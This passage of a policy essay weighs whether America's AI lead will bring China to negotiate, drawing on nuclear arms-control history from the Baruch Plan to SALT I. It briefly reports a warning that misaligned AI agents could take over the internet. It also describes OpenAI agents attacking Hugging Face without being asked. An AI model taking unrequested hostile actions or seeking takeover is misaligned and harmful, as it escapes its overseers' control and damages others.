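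At the UN Security Council that month, Amodei suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Altman also asked the council for fast, shared reporting of incidents. In November, Amodei praised the US-China incident channel and wanted Washington to seek coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls". By then he was asking for both negotiation and a protected lead, although he still wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

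The timing may explain the change. Anthropic's May paper looks ahead to a commanding American lead by 2028. But in September Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet. If he is right, a government that waited for a two-year lead before negotiating could be too late.

A wide lead could also make China less willing to agree to a deal. In the formal models of a pause, a large gap makes the trailing side less willing to stop. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. He would still use American strength, but as a threat to carry out if China refuses rather than an advantage to lock in first.

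Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the United States has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Anthropic's paper gives the size of the lead in months but discusses Beijing's reaction much less. If Chinese leaders thought they were about to fall two years behind permanently, they might take more risks to prevent it.

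Other critics point to the companies' interests. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. From the right, an opinion article in The Daily Wire accuses the company of using real geopolitical risks to justify regulation that would protect its market position. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry promoted the idea of a race with China, in years when the technology company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. These interests are a reason to check the companies' estimates against independent ones, but they don't show that the argument about negotiation is wrong. Anthropic's proposals would also restrict Anthropic itself.

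### Where the positions part

| | Will the lead last? | What does talking cost? | How large are the shared dangers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bessent | Yes, if the United States works to keep it | Little while America is ahead | Large enough to justify warnings and shared testing practices |
| Trump | Only if rules don't slow American companies | Little for a dialogue, a lot for binding rules | Small beside the benefits |
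| Chu | Her argument works either way | Less than not talking | Her argument doesn't depend on them |
| McGuire | China believes it can catch up | It may give China technology | China won't accept real limits yet, whatever their size |
| Amodei | It could grow with tighter chip controls | Little if the controls stay | Very large and growing |

Americans disagree about how long their lead will last partly because some measure it in chips, where it is much larger, and others in models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* explains that Chinese companies, especially start-ups, lack computing power partly because of export controls and partly because they have less money to spend. That suggests some of the American advantage would survive looser controls. People who focus on chips can be more patient in negotiations than those who focus on models, who may want to settle terms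 before the gap closes.

Americans disagree less about the risks of talking itself than their rhetoric suggests. Trump agreed to the incident channel and Amodei applauded it, and it carries little of the technical detail that worries McGuire. People disagree more about what talks might lead to, especially trading away chip controls for Chinese promises or limiting American companies. Chu's case for talking doesn't justify either, because Washington can collect information without making concessions.

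The size of the shared dangers matters most for limits on AI capabilities. Analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely out-of-control AI is to cause a catastrophe, though some thought one would threaten both countries. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing globally, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

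The same event can support a high or a low estimate of the danger. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei treats this as a warning of what more capable agents might do. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using those models for defence, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. He concluded that the bigger danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. People who think Amodei exaggerates can also cite the attack, because it hurt no one and did little economic damage.

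## Why would China negotiate from behind?

Chinese officials don't accept that they are negotiating from behind, and they present the AI talks as a conversation between two major powers. They ask for equal treatment, human control of AI and a say for more countries, and they object to safety rules that would hold back development. A trailing country can still have good reasons to talk, including fear of the other side's technology. But being behind is not enough to make a government negotiate. China has been far behind in nuclear weapons for six decades and has mostly refused to negotiate over them.

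### Talks between equals

Xi rejected the idea behind Bessent's claim 18 months before Bessent made it. When he met Biden in Lima in November 2024, he said one lesson of the previous four years was that the two countries should treat each other as equals. Neither should suppress the other from a "position of strength", he said, or deny it legitimate development in order to stay ahead, according to the Xinhua reporters Han and Yang. He also named China's right to development as one of four red lines, along with Taiwan, democracy and human rights, and China's political path. He called AI a global challenge that required the two countries to cooperate. So Xi wanted to work with Washington on AI, but had ruled out the basis on which Bessent later offered talks.

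He has put it more gently to Trump. In Washington in September 2026, he said the two sides could solve their trade problems in a spirit of "equality, mutual respect and mutual benefit", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). In Shenzhen, he said the new relationship rested on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", Xinhua reported. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, had used the same phrase at the New York dinner where Bessent gave his November speech, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Bessent asked for a relationship that sounds almost identical, based on "balance and reciprocity", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

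The two men may have meant different things by "reciprocity". Xie used 对等, which suggests dealings between counterparts of the same standing. China Daily translated Bessent's word as 互惠, which means that both sides benefit, even if they are very unequal. A translator's choice is weak evidence, but the difference fits their positions. Bessent offers China something useful from a stronger position, while Xi wants Washington to stop treating itself as the stronger side.

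Human control is the other constant in Xi's remarks. At the White House arrival ceremony in September, he said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). This principle suits a country that is behind because it applies equally to both sides and sets no capability level at which either must stop, so China can accept it and continue catching up. It also overlaps with what Washington wants, since Bessent spoke in November of keeping human judgment in command.

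Xi puts less weight on danger when he speaks to a wider audience. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that AI and the digital economy were engines of growth. He called for the broad use of AI and an open and "nondiscriminatory" environment for cooperation. He did not mention AI's risks in that passage, although he raised them with Trump the same day. A day earlier, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, Xi (2026) told business leaders that a uniform approach would not work for economies at different stages of development. He was talking about economic cooperation in general, but Chinese diplomats could easily use the same argument against a single set of AI rules.

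Beijing worries that Washington will use safety as a reason to keep China behind. In an editorial on 12 November, China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) finds "a grander ambition to compete over norms" in Bessent's promise to roll out American values to the world. If Chinese officials agree, they will examine even a harmless testing standard for ways it favours American companies.

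### A say for more countries

China had set out most of these positions before the official talks began. In October 2023, a month before Xi and Biden agreed to hold them, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. In it, China says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back, and wants developing countries to have more say. The initiative also calls for human control and a testing system based on risk levels.

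In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who attended, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi described it as China's answer to the call of the Global South, the mostly poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

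In November 2026, China's legislature had just ratified the WAICO agreement, and the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post based on a ministry briefing. The ministry said that China still had to get the organisation running, and that it would focus on practical cooperation and on helping poorer countries develop their own AI capabilities. WAICO's published aims include making AI safe, but the ministry did not describe any inspections or limits.

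China has weaker models than the US, but within WAICO it is the main supplier of something most other members want. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Zhou Bo, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's security studies centre, describes China's cooperation abroad as largely about open-source AI, infrastructure and training for the Global South. WAICO probably makes Beijing less dependent on talks with Washington, since a government with an alternative can more easily turn down a bad offer. But it can't replace those talks entirely, because none of its members can warn China about an accident with an American model.

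A private dialogue between two powers also fits poorly with China's call for every country to have a voice. But Beijing may see the two as complementary, since it can settle urgent matters with Washington and still tell other countries that the rules should be made at the UN or in WAICO.

### Who decides what is serious

The October post by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), the account linked to Chinese state television, gives three directions for the November round: shared risk grades, rules for reporting incidents, and a broader setting for the talks. These are the account's own summary, not an official list of China's aims. It isn't clear how broad the setting is meant to be. The post's heading mentions a wider framework of exchange between China and the United States, while the text below asks for full Chinese participation and for more countries to be heard. The word "multilateral" comes from a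 summary by the website that republished the post.

Yuyuan Tantian puts definitions first because it thinks the two sides can't coordinate on anything later if they disagree about what a major risk is. It also argues that without reports there would be no record of past cases to show how the risks develop. Scholars in Beijing had made similar requests before the September summit. Zhou wanted clear conditions for when the two governments should contact each other, and his colleague Sun Chenghao wanted them to agree on which incidents require notification and which departments are responsible.

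The definition matters because it determines who has to confess to what. The two countries' companies build and release AI differently, so each possible threshold would fall more heavily on one of them:

| If a "serious" incident means | Side that would probably report more |
| --- | --- |
| A developer loses control of a model above a set level of capability | The United States, whose companies have the most capable models |
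| Criminals use a downloadable model in a large cyberattack | China, because many of its leading models are open-weight |
| A company copies a rival's model through distillation | China, if the American accusations are right |
| An AI agent causes damage above a set amount | Whichever country uses agents more widely |

If the governments leave "serious incident" vague, each will interpret it to suit itself. The leading side has less to fear from that. Washington could decide that Beijing had hidden a serious incident and respond by tightening export controls, which it has done before for other reasons. If Washington kept quiet about an incident at an American AI company, Beijing could do much less to American AI companies in response, although it could restrict rare earths. If Beijing expects Washington to judge its conduct, it has good reason to want written terms, even strict ones, because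 they would bind Washington too.

This may explain why the Chinese post goes further than Bessent. According to EconoTimes, he said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, which would allow warnings but not require them. Yuyuan Tantian wants to require them, with some consequence for a side that ignores the obligation. If Chinese models caught up, a duty based on capability would bind China as much as the United States, and Beijing's interest in strict rules might fade.

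Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be harder for both governments, since Trump opposes new duties for American companies and few Chinese companies publish safety tests.

### What Beijing could gain or lose

Of China's motives for negotiating, fear of American AI probably depends most on being behind. Lizzi Lee, in the DigiChina forum on the May summit, concludes that worry about Claude Mythos gives Beijing "a real incentive" to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattack escalation and crisis communication. A country without the strongest hacking model can't use it to find the holes in its own networks before attackers do. In the same forum, Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, suggested that Washington consider extending a "protective umbrella" to China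 for defensive uses of AI. Only the leading side could make such an offer, so Bessent may be right here that the American lead gives China a reason to negotiate.

Lee also says Beijing has reason to be careful, because it sees AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, as a chance to leap ahead and wants both rules and rapid deployment. Chinese negotiators may therefore support warnings about accidents but resist anything that delays the use of agents.

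China also has more to learn from official contact than the United States does, at least about AI models, because the best American models are closed. Chinese officials could ask how American companies test these models and who in Washington would know if one got out of control. The answers would be useful for safety, but some would also help Chinese developers, as critics of the talks fear.

Talks also appeal to China because they can raise its standing. Researchers at Fudan University interpreted Bessent's May interview as both a show of American strength and the first public American acknowledgement that China is a peer in AI. Each government could emphasize the interpretation it preferred. This ambiguity probably helps the talks, because Xi would find it harder to send officials to a dialogue that Washington openly described as a product of Chinese weakness.

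China seems to want relief from export controls without accepting Washington's right to set the conditions, which is much harder to get than conditional sales. Fudan University's researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable" test of whether either side is sincere. Yet when Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each, Nvidia had delivered none by late May. The American rules gave Washington a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering. The researchers doubt that China will accept such sales in place of fair access to the market. If Beijing were in the talks mainly for chips, it might have been expected to accept them.

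China also has good reasons to refuse. A freeze on capabilities at current levels would keep it in second place, and Xi's red line on development suggests he would reject one. Even an incident report could expose some of what an inspection would, if a Chinese company had to explain how a model escaped control and which chips it was running on.

### China's refusal to negotiate over nuclear weapons

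Trailing countries do not necessarily want talks, as China has shown with nuclear weapons. It has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). For years Washington tried to bring China into formal discussions, but Beijing resisted, arguing that its arsenal was far smaller.

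In 2020, Trump's first administration invited China to join its arms control talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that China would happily take part the next day if the United States came down to China's level, but said he knew this would not happen. At today's numbers, the United States would have to scrap almost nine-tenths of its warheads to match China. Without such cuts, China could expect the larger powers to propose limits that preserved their advantage, so it saw little point in attending.

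Chinese and American officials held arms-control consultations in November 2023, the first in almost five years. In July 2024, China suspended them in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension had little to do with the size of either country's arsenal, so it is weaker evidence about how a gap affects negotiation. But cancelling talks only works as a punishment if the other side values them more, and Beijing evidently thought that Washington did.

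China suspended the consultations two months after the Geneva meeting on AI. They were still suspended four months later, when Xi and Biden made their Lima promise on human control. So China was willing to make a promise about AI and nuclear weapons, which didn't require counting or capping warheads, while it was refusing to discuss the weapons themselves.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and Trump wants a replacement that includes China. The expiry could make China either less or more willing to negotiate. China now has a stronger case that the two larger powers should limit their arsenals first. But those powers are also free to build more weapons, which gives China more reason to care about what they agree to.

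China shifted its position slightly on 19 November in Shenzhen, when it agreed to the three-way format it had long avoided. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin declared that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) point out in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the declaration has no limits on weapons and no date for the dialogue. Putin conceded afterwards that the meeting had not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions.

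Xi also called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, according to Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* (2026). A ban would eliminate the gap between the three countries' arsenals. Since nobody expects one soon, Xi could propose it without slowing China's rapid expansion of its arsenal, which Meduza describes in the same report.

China's nuclear diplomacy is strong evidence against the broad claim that a trailing side wants to negotiate, because decades of enormous American advantage produced no agreement with China on limits. It is weaker evidence against a narrower claim about risk reduction, because in both the Lima promise and the Shenzhen declaration China agreed to measures that don't limit its forces. China also agreed to the three-way dialogue while its arsenal was growing, as the parity explanation would predict, but one vague declaration at a summit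 Xi was hosting can't settle whether that explanation is right.

### Why AI might be different

A country can feel secure with far fewer nuclear weapons than its rival. China has long relied on having enough warheads survive an attack to strike back, which doesn't require matching the American total. Being behind in AI may feel less secure. If an American model can find flaws in Chinese telephone networks that no Chinese model can find, having a smaller number of good models would not obviously deter an attack the way surviving warheads do. China could threaten to retaliate in other ways, but it would still want to know how to prevent an attack or an accident.

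China also has less reason to keep its AI models secret than its nuclear weapons. A small nuclear force is safer when the enemy doesn't know exactly where it is, so disclosure is more dangerous for China, which has fewer weapons, than for the United States. Chinese AI companies already publish many of their models, and an exchange about how to test them would reveal less that is vital to China's defence. China's supply of chips is more sensitive than its models, and Beijing might see an agreement that required inspectors to count chips as much like a nuclear inspection.

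Criminals are also a more immediate problem with AI than with nuclear weapons. They can download a capable model but can't easily obtain a nuclear missile, so the two governments have a common threat to discuss regardless of which is ahead.

Xi can also more plausibly present AI talks as a meeting of equals than he could nuclear talks. In AI, China is one of two parties and trails the United States by months. In nuclear talks, it would be a distant third, thousands of warheads behind the United States and Russia, which have decades of experience negotiating with each other.

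The largest difference may be that Washington wanted China to discuss limits on nuclear weapons, whereas on AI it has so far proposed warnings and an exchange of testing methods. If American officials instead proposed a cap on AI training that preserved their lead, China's nuclear record suggests that Beijing would refuse, and might tell Washington to come down to China's level first.

The AI dialogue could also end the way the 2024 consultations did. In Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump that the United States had to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt. Xi met Trump despite new chip restrictions three days earlier, but a large sale of arms to Taiwan would be a harder test of his willingness to talk.

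## What happened in nuclear talks when one side was ahead?

The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons for most of the period from 1945 to 1972. The two governments did not agree on any limits while the United States had a monopoly. In 1963, when the United States was still far ahead, they banned some kinds of nuclear tests. They first limited their missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up, but did not limit multiple warheads, where the American lead was widest. These cases help in judging Bessent's claim because many of the officials' private papers are now public and the results of the talks are known.

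### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan in a speech. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would inspect and license the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing bombs, but only after the authority was working and governments had agreed on punishments for violators. Baruch said that a country asked to relinquish "winning weapons" needed "more than words to reassure it" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

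Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan with the opposite order:

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | A survey of uranium and thorium, with inspection | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Go last, once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment of violators | International, with no veto in the Security Council | Under each country's own laws, and the veto stays |
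| If the process stops halfway | The United States still has its bombs and knows more about Soviet resources | The United States has no bombs and knows little more than before |

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the order of steps in Baruch's plan a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington would give up little in the early stages and could learn what it wanted to know, then walk away. The American commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same objection at the time. He wrote that Moscow had only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Baruch, he said, was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

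Any sequence of steps would have exposed one side before the other, so it is hard to think of one that both would have accepted. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that Washington could have learned enough from any inspection scheme without Moscow seeing the scheme as a threat to its existence. Inspectors who located Soviet atomic plants would also have identified potential targets. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem in arms control generally, but the US atomic monopoly made it worse because only the United States could have launched an atomic attack on the sites inspectors found.

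Stalin probably wouldn't have accepted a fairer plan either. In August 1945, he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November 1946, Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for saying nothing about international control. He proposed adding permanent control and special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days. Holloway thinks they wanted a reasonable-sounding alternative that would deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly, and that this doesn't mean they believed an agreement was possible or desirable. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

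The Soviet Union, which was behind, did negotiate, as Bessent would expect, but it wanted publicity and information. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Moscow hoped to learn as much as it could about the American programme. McGuire fears something similar from China. By mid-1946, the Americans were also negotiating mainly for propaganda.

American officials had expected their nuclear monopoly to help them more in negotiations than it did. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, advised Baruch that possessing the bomb should help in negotiating peace treaties with the countries defeated in the Second World War. Leahy wanted no limit on American bomb production until governments had ratified those treaties and inspection had been "developed, tested, and found effective". Secretary of State James Byrnes tried to use the bomb as leverage in talks with the Soviets, but realised it wasn't helping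 and moved to a more cooperative plan in late 1945.

Many Americans also thought they could wait. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime science, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. An official who expects a ten-year lead has little reason to trade it for an untested inspection system.

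The lead was also narrower than the word "monopoly" suggests. The United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and talks might have revealed how few there were. The United States was demobilising its army while the Soviet Union kept large forces in Europe, and Washington saw the bomb as compensation for this disadvantage. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's history of the bomb project, this imbalance is why the United States refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls.

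Some Americans wanted to use the lead more directly. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Truman never tried this. The public was tired of war, American planners didn't know where to find many of the targets, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. The monopoly gave Washington no practical way to force Moscow to accept its terms.

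The UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal might have been possible in a few other circumstances. One is parity in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made an even bargain easier to find. They consider this a remote possibility, like Stalin dying in 1945 or a much smaller conflict over Europe. The plan failed for so many reasons that we can't tell from this case how much the US nuclear monopoly contributed.

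### The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963

By 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, but the United States had far more weapons. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told senators in August that it had tens of thousands of warheads, and that the Soviet Union had only a fraction as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. Time magazine estimated that about 33,000 American warheads were ready for use. The Soviet Union led in very large bombs. It had exploded a device of about 60 megatons in 1961, and McNamara thought it could produce a 100-megaton version. The Americans had more experience of testing underground.

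American and Soviet diplomats had been trying to ban all nuclear tests since 1958. Fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed people around the world, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the failure of those talks to a disagreement over inspections. Scientists could detect most underground explosions from a distance but couldn't always tell a small one from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to a share of the suspicious sites. It first asked for about 20 visits a year. By early 1963, Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three.

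They never closed that small gap. Khrushchev later wrote that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Earlier, President Dwight Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to qualified observers. The Soviets had a weakness to hide from inspectors, so American superiority made the comprehensive ban harder to agree on, even though Kennedy wanted it.

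On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev proposed a narrower treaty that would ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allow them underground. According to the Arms Control Association, he said this would avoid the problem of inspections. Each country could check on the other from outside its borders, for example by sampling the air for radioactive debris. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a text within the month and signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

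#### Would a ban preserve the American advantage?

Some Americans supported a test ban because they expected it to keep the United States ahead. If neither country could test, neither could learn much more, so the one that already knew more would keep its lead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), the heads of the armed services, reported this argument and rejected it in a memorandum to McNamara that April. The memorandum was about the comprehensive ban, which the United States was still proposing at the time.

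Their first objection was that the United States wasn't ahead in everything. The Soviets knew more about very large bombs and about the effects of explosions at high altitude. Their second was that the Soviets could cheat by developing small weapons with underground tests too weak to detect. They also thought that a lead had to be renewed, and wrote that the United States could stay superior "only through an energetic test program in all environments". If they were right, a freeze would leave a country that was pulling ahead with only a temporary lead.

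The Joint Chiefs of Staff applied similar reasoning to the limited test ban in their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). One of their criteria was that the Soviet Union must have no significant advantage in nuclear technology when the treaty was ratified. They saw "reasonable doubt" that the treaty would meet this criterion, because the Soviets probably knew more about very large bombs, some effects of nuclear explosions, and missile defence. The treaty would also stop the United States from doing some experiments it needed to catch up, such as testing whether its missile silos could survive a nearby explosion. They acknowledged an initial American advantage in underground testing, but still called the treaty "militarily disadvantageous" and concluded that it would need "overriding nonmilitary considerations" to be in the national interest.

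The generals' objections show why a lead shouldn't be treated as a single quantity. The United States was ahead by almost any overall measure, but they judged the treaty by the categories in which it was behind. Bessent's officials could face the same problem if they asked American agencies to approve a limit on AI. A country seven months ahead overall might still trail in cheap open-weight models or industrial robots, and the agency responsible for that area could object.

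McNamara answered the Chiefs' points in his testimony. He said the United States didn't need a 100-megaton bomb because several smaller ones could do more damage. Experts generally agreed that even a sudden series of Soviet tests couldn't produce a significant or permanent lead. McNamara had also argued inside the government that the country faced more risk without a treaty than with one. Kennedy was especially worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he hoped a ban would put pressure on China to stop its programme.

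The Chiefs came to support the treaty after the White House met their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring. General Curtis LeMay, who led the Air Force, said he would probably have advised against the treaty before it was signed but now supported ratifying it, according to Papers Past's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*. General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers, still opposed it. According to a senator's account reported in Time, Power argued that only American superiority was deterring war and that the country might lose that superiority under the treaty. McNamara and Power both believed the United States was far ahead, but McNamara thought this made the treaty safe, while Power thought it made the treaty risky. Bessent and Trump likewise draw different conclusions from the American lead in AI.

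#### What American strength explains

McNamara came close to making Bessent's claim when he told the senators that "this treaty is a product of Western strength" and that further progress on arms control depended on maintaining that strength. He had good reason to put it this way, because he was trying to win votes from senators who feared weakness.

The timing doesn't support him very well. Burr and Montford note that Washington had raised the idea of a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and that Khrushchev rejected it out of hand until late spring 1963. The United States was ahead in all those years, but other things changed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, talks on a full ban stalled over inspectors, and Kennedy made a conciliatory speech in June 1963. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed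 Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as a country that refused to cooperate.

American strength better explains why Washington could agree to a treaty. McNamara could promise that cheating wouldn't upset the balance because the American stockpile was already so large. This supports Bessent's claim that a lead makes agreement less risky for the leading side. It offers little support for his claim about the trailing side's motives, since Khrushchev wanted a treaty that wouldn't expose how far behind the Soviet Union was.

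The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it, an important gain for public health. It did much less to slow the arms race. France and China refused to join, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union routinely tested weapons underground. A 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books called disarmament negotiations a "theater of delusion" and cited the treaty as the outstanding example. It argued that testing had increased after 1963 and had helped perfect new weapons, including multiple warheads.

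### Multiple-warhead missiles

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) is one of several warheads that a single missile can send to different targets. The United States first flight-tested missiles with MIRVs in August 1968. It wanted them partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and they were also a cheap way to add warheads without building more missiles.

Missiles with several warheads give an advantage to whichever side shoots first. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for every enemy missile it destroys. If each carries three, one missile might destroy three in their silos. When both sides have such weapons, each has more reason to fear a surprise attack and to launch early in a crisis.

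To be verifiable without inspectors, a ban on MIRVs would have had to come before either country finished testing them. Satellites could count missile silos but couldn't see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. But flight tests were visible from a distance, because the warheads separated and fell along different paths. Watching for tests was the easiest means of verification, and a ban on them could have kept MIRVs out of both arsenals. Once one side had a proven system, the other would have to worry that it had secretly put MIRVs on existing missiles, even if flight tests stopped.

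The two governments missed their first chance for talks within a week of the first American MIRV tests. President Lyndon Johnson was about to announce a summit that would open talks on strategic weapons, but he called it off when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began only in November 1969, under President Richard Nixon. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, had urged Nixon to suspend MIRV tests before they began, but Nixon refused.

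In April 1970, the Senate voted by 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend further deployment of strategic weapons. Each side then proposed a MIRV ban in Vienna:

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on the ground | Required | None |

The American proposal to ban MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target) would have stopped the Soviets from testing them, after the Americans had already been doing so for 20 months. It would also have let the United States keep producing MIRVs in case the ban collapsed. The Soviet proposal would have stopped American production while letting Soviet engineers catch up. The United States also asked for inspectors, which was the issue that had made talks on a full nuclear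 test ban fail, though some American officials thought a ban on flight tests didn't need them. Neither side worked hard to find a compromise, and the United States deployed its first missiles with MIRVs in June 1970.

#### Kissinger's regret

The 1972 agreements didn't limit MIRVs. The Soviet Union began flight-testing its own in 1973 and deployed them from the middle of the decade, about five years after the United States did. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads. By about 1980, the Soviet Union had 308 launchers for its biggest missile, the SS-18, which could carry up to ten warheads. With ten on each, those missiles would have carried 3,080 warheads, nearly three for each of the 1,054 American silos. American politicians argued for much of the next few years about whether a Soviet first strike could wipe out their land-based missiles.

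Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, told reporters in December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world." But in his 1979 memoir, he argued that giving up both MIRVs and missile defence would have ruined the chance of any agreement and left the Soviet Union strategically superior.

It is unclear whether he could have gotten a ban. The Soviet delegation hadn't pressed for one when the talks opened, and there is little evidence of what Moscow would have accepted. A ban on tests in 1970 would have kept the Soviet Union behind in a weapon that the United States already understood, so Moscow had reason to refuse one. It might have found a ban easier to accept in early 1968, before either country had tested, but the talks hadn't begun by then.

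The United States never seriously offered to give up its head start. Some officials and most of the Senate wanted to, but Nixon and the Pentagon saw MIRVs as the answer to the growing number of Soviet missiles. This is the clearest of the four cases in which a leading side had little interest in binding itself, and the one in which the leading side came closest to admitting a mistake.

Agreement on MIRVs became easier after the Soviet Union tested them. In November 1974, the US and the Soviet Union agreed in principle that each could put them on up to 1,320 launchers. A treaty signed in 1993 would have banned them on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

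### SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972

On 26 May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A five-year Interim Agreement stopped both countries from building more launchers for long-range missiles. The negotiators had already agreed in 1971 on measures to prevent accidental nuclear war.

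The strongest evidence that near-parity helped is the Soviet response to an earlier proposal. In January 1964, Johnson suggested a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic missiles, bombers and defences. The United States then had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, and the Soviets refused. They spent the rest of the decade building, and by about 1970 they had more land-based missiles than the Americans. In 1972, Brezhnev signed a narrower freeze on launchers, once a freeze would no longer keep his country far behind.

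Neither side was equal to the other in every category, so the negotiators had to balance different strengths:

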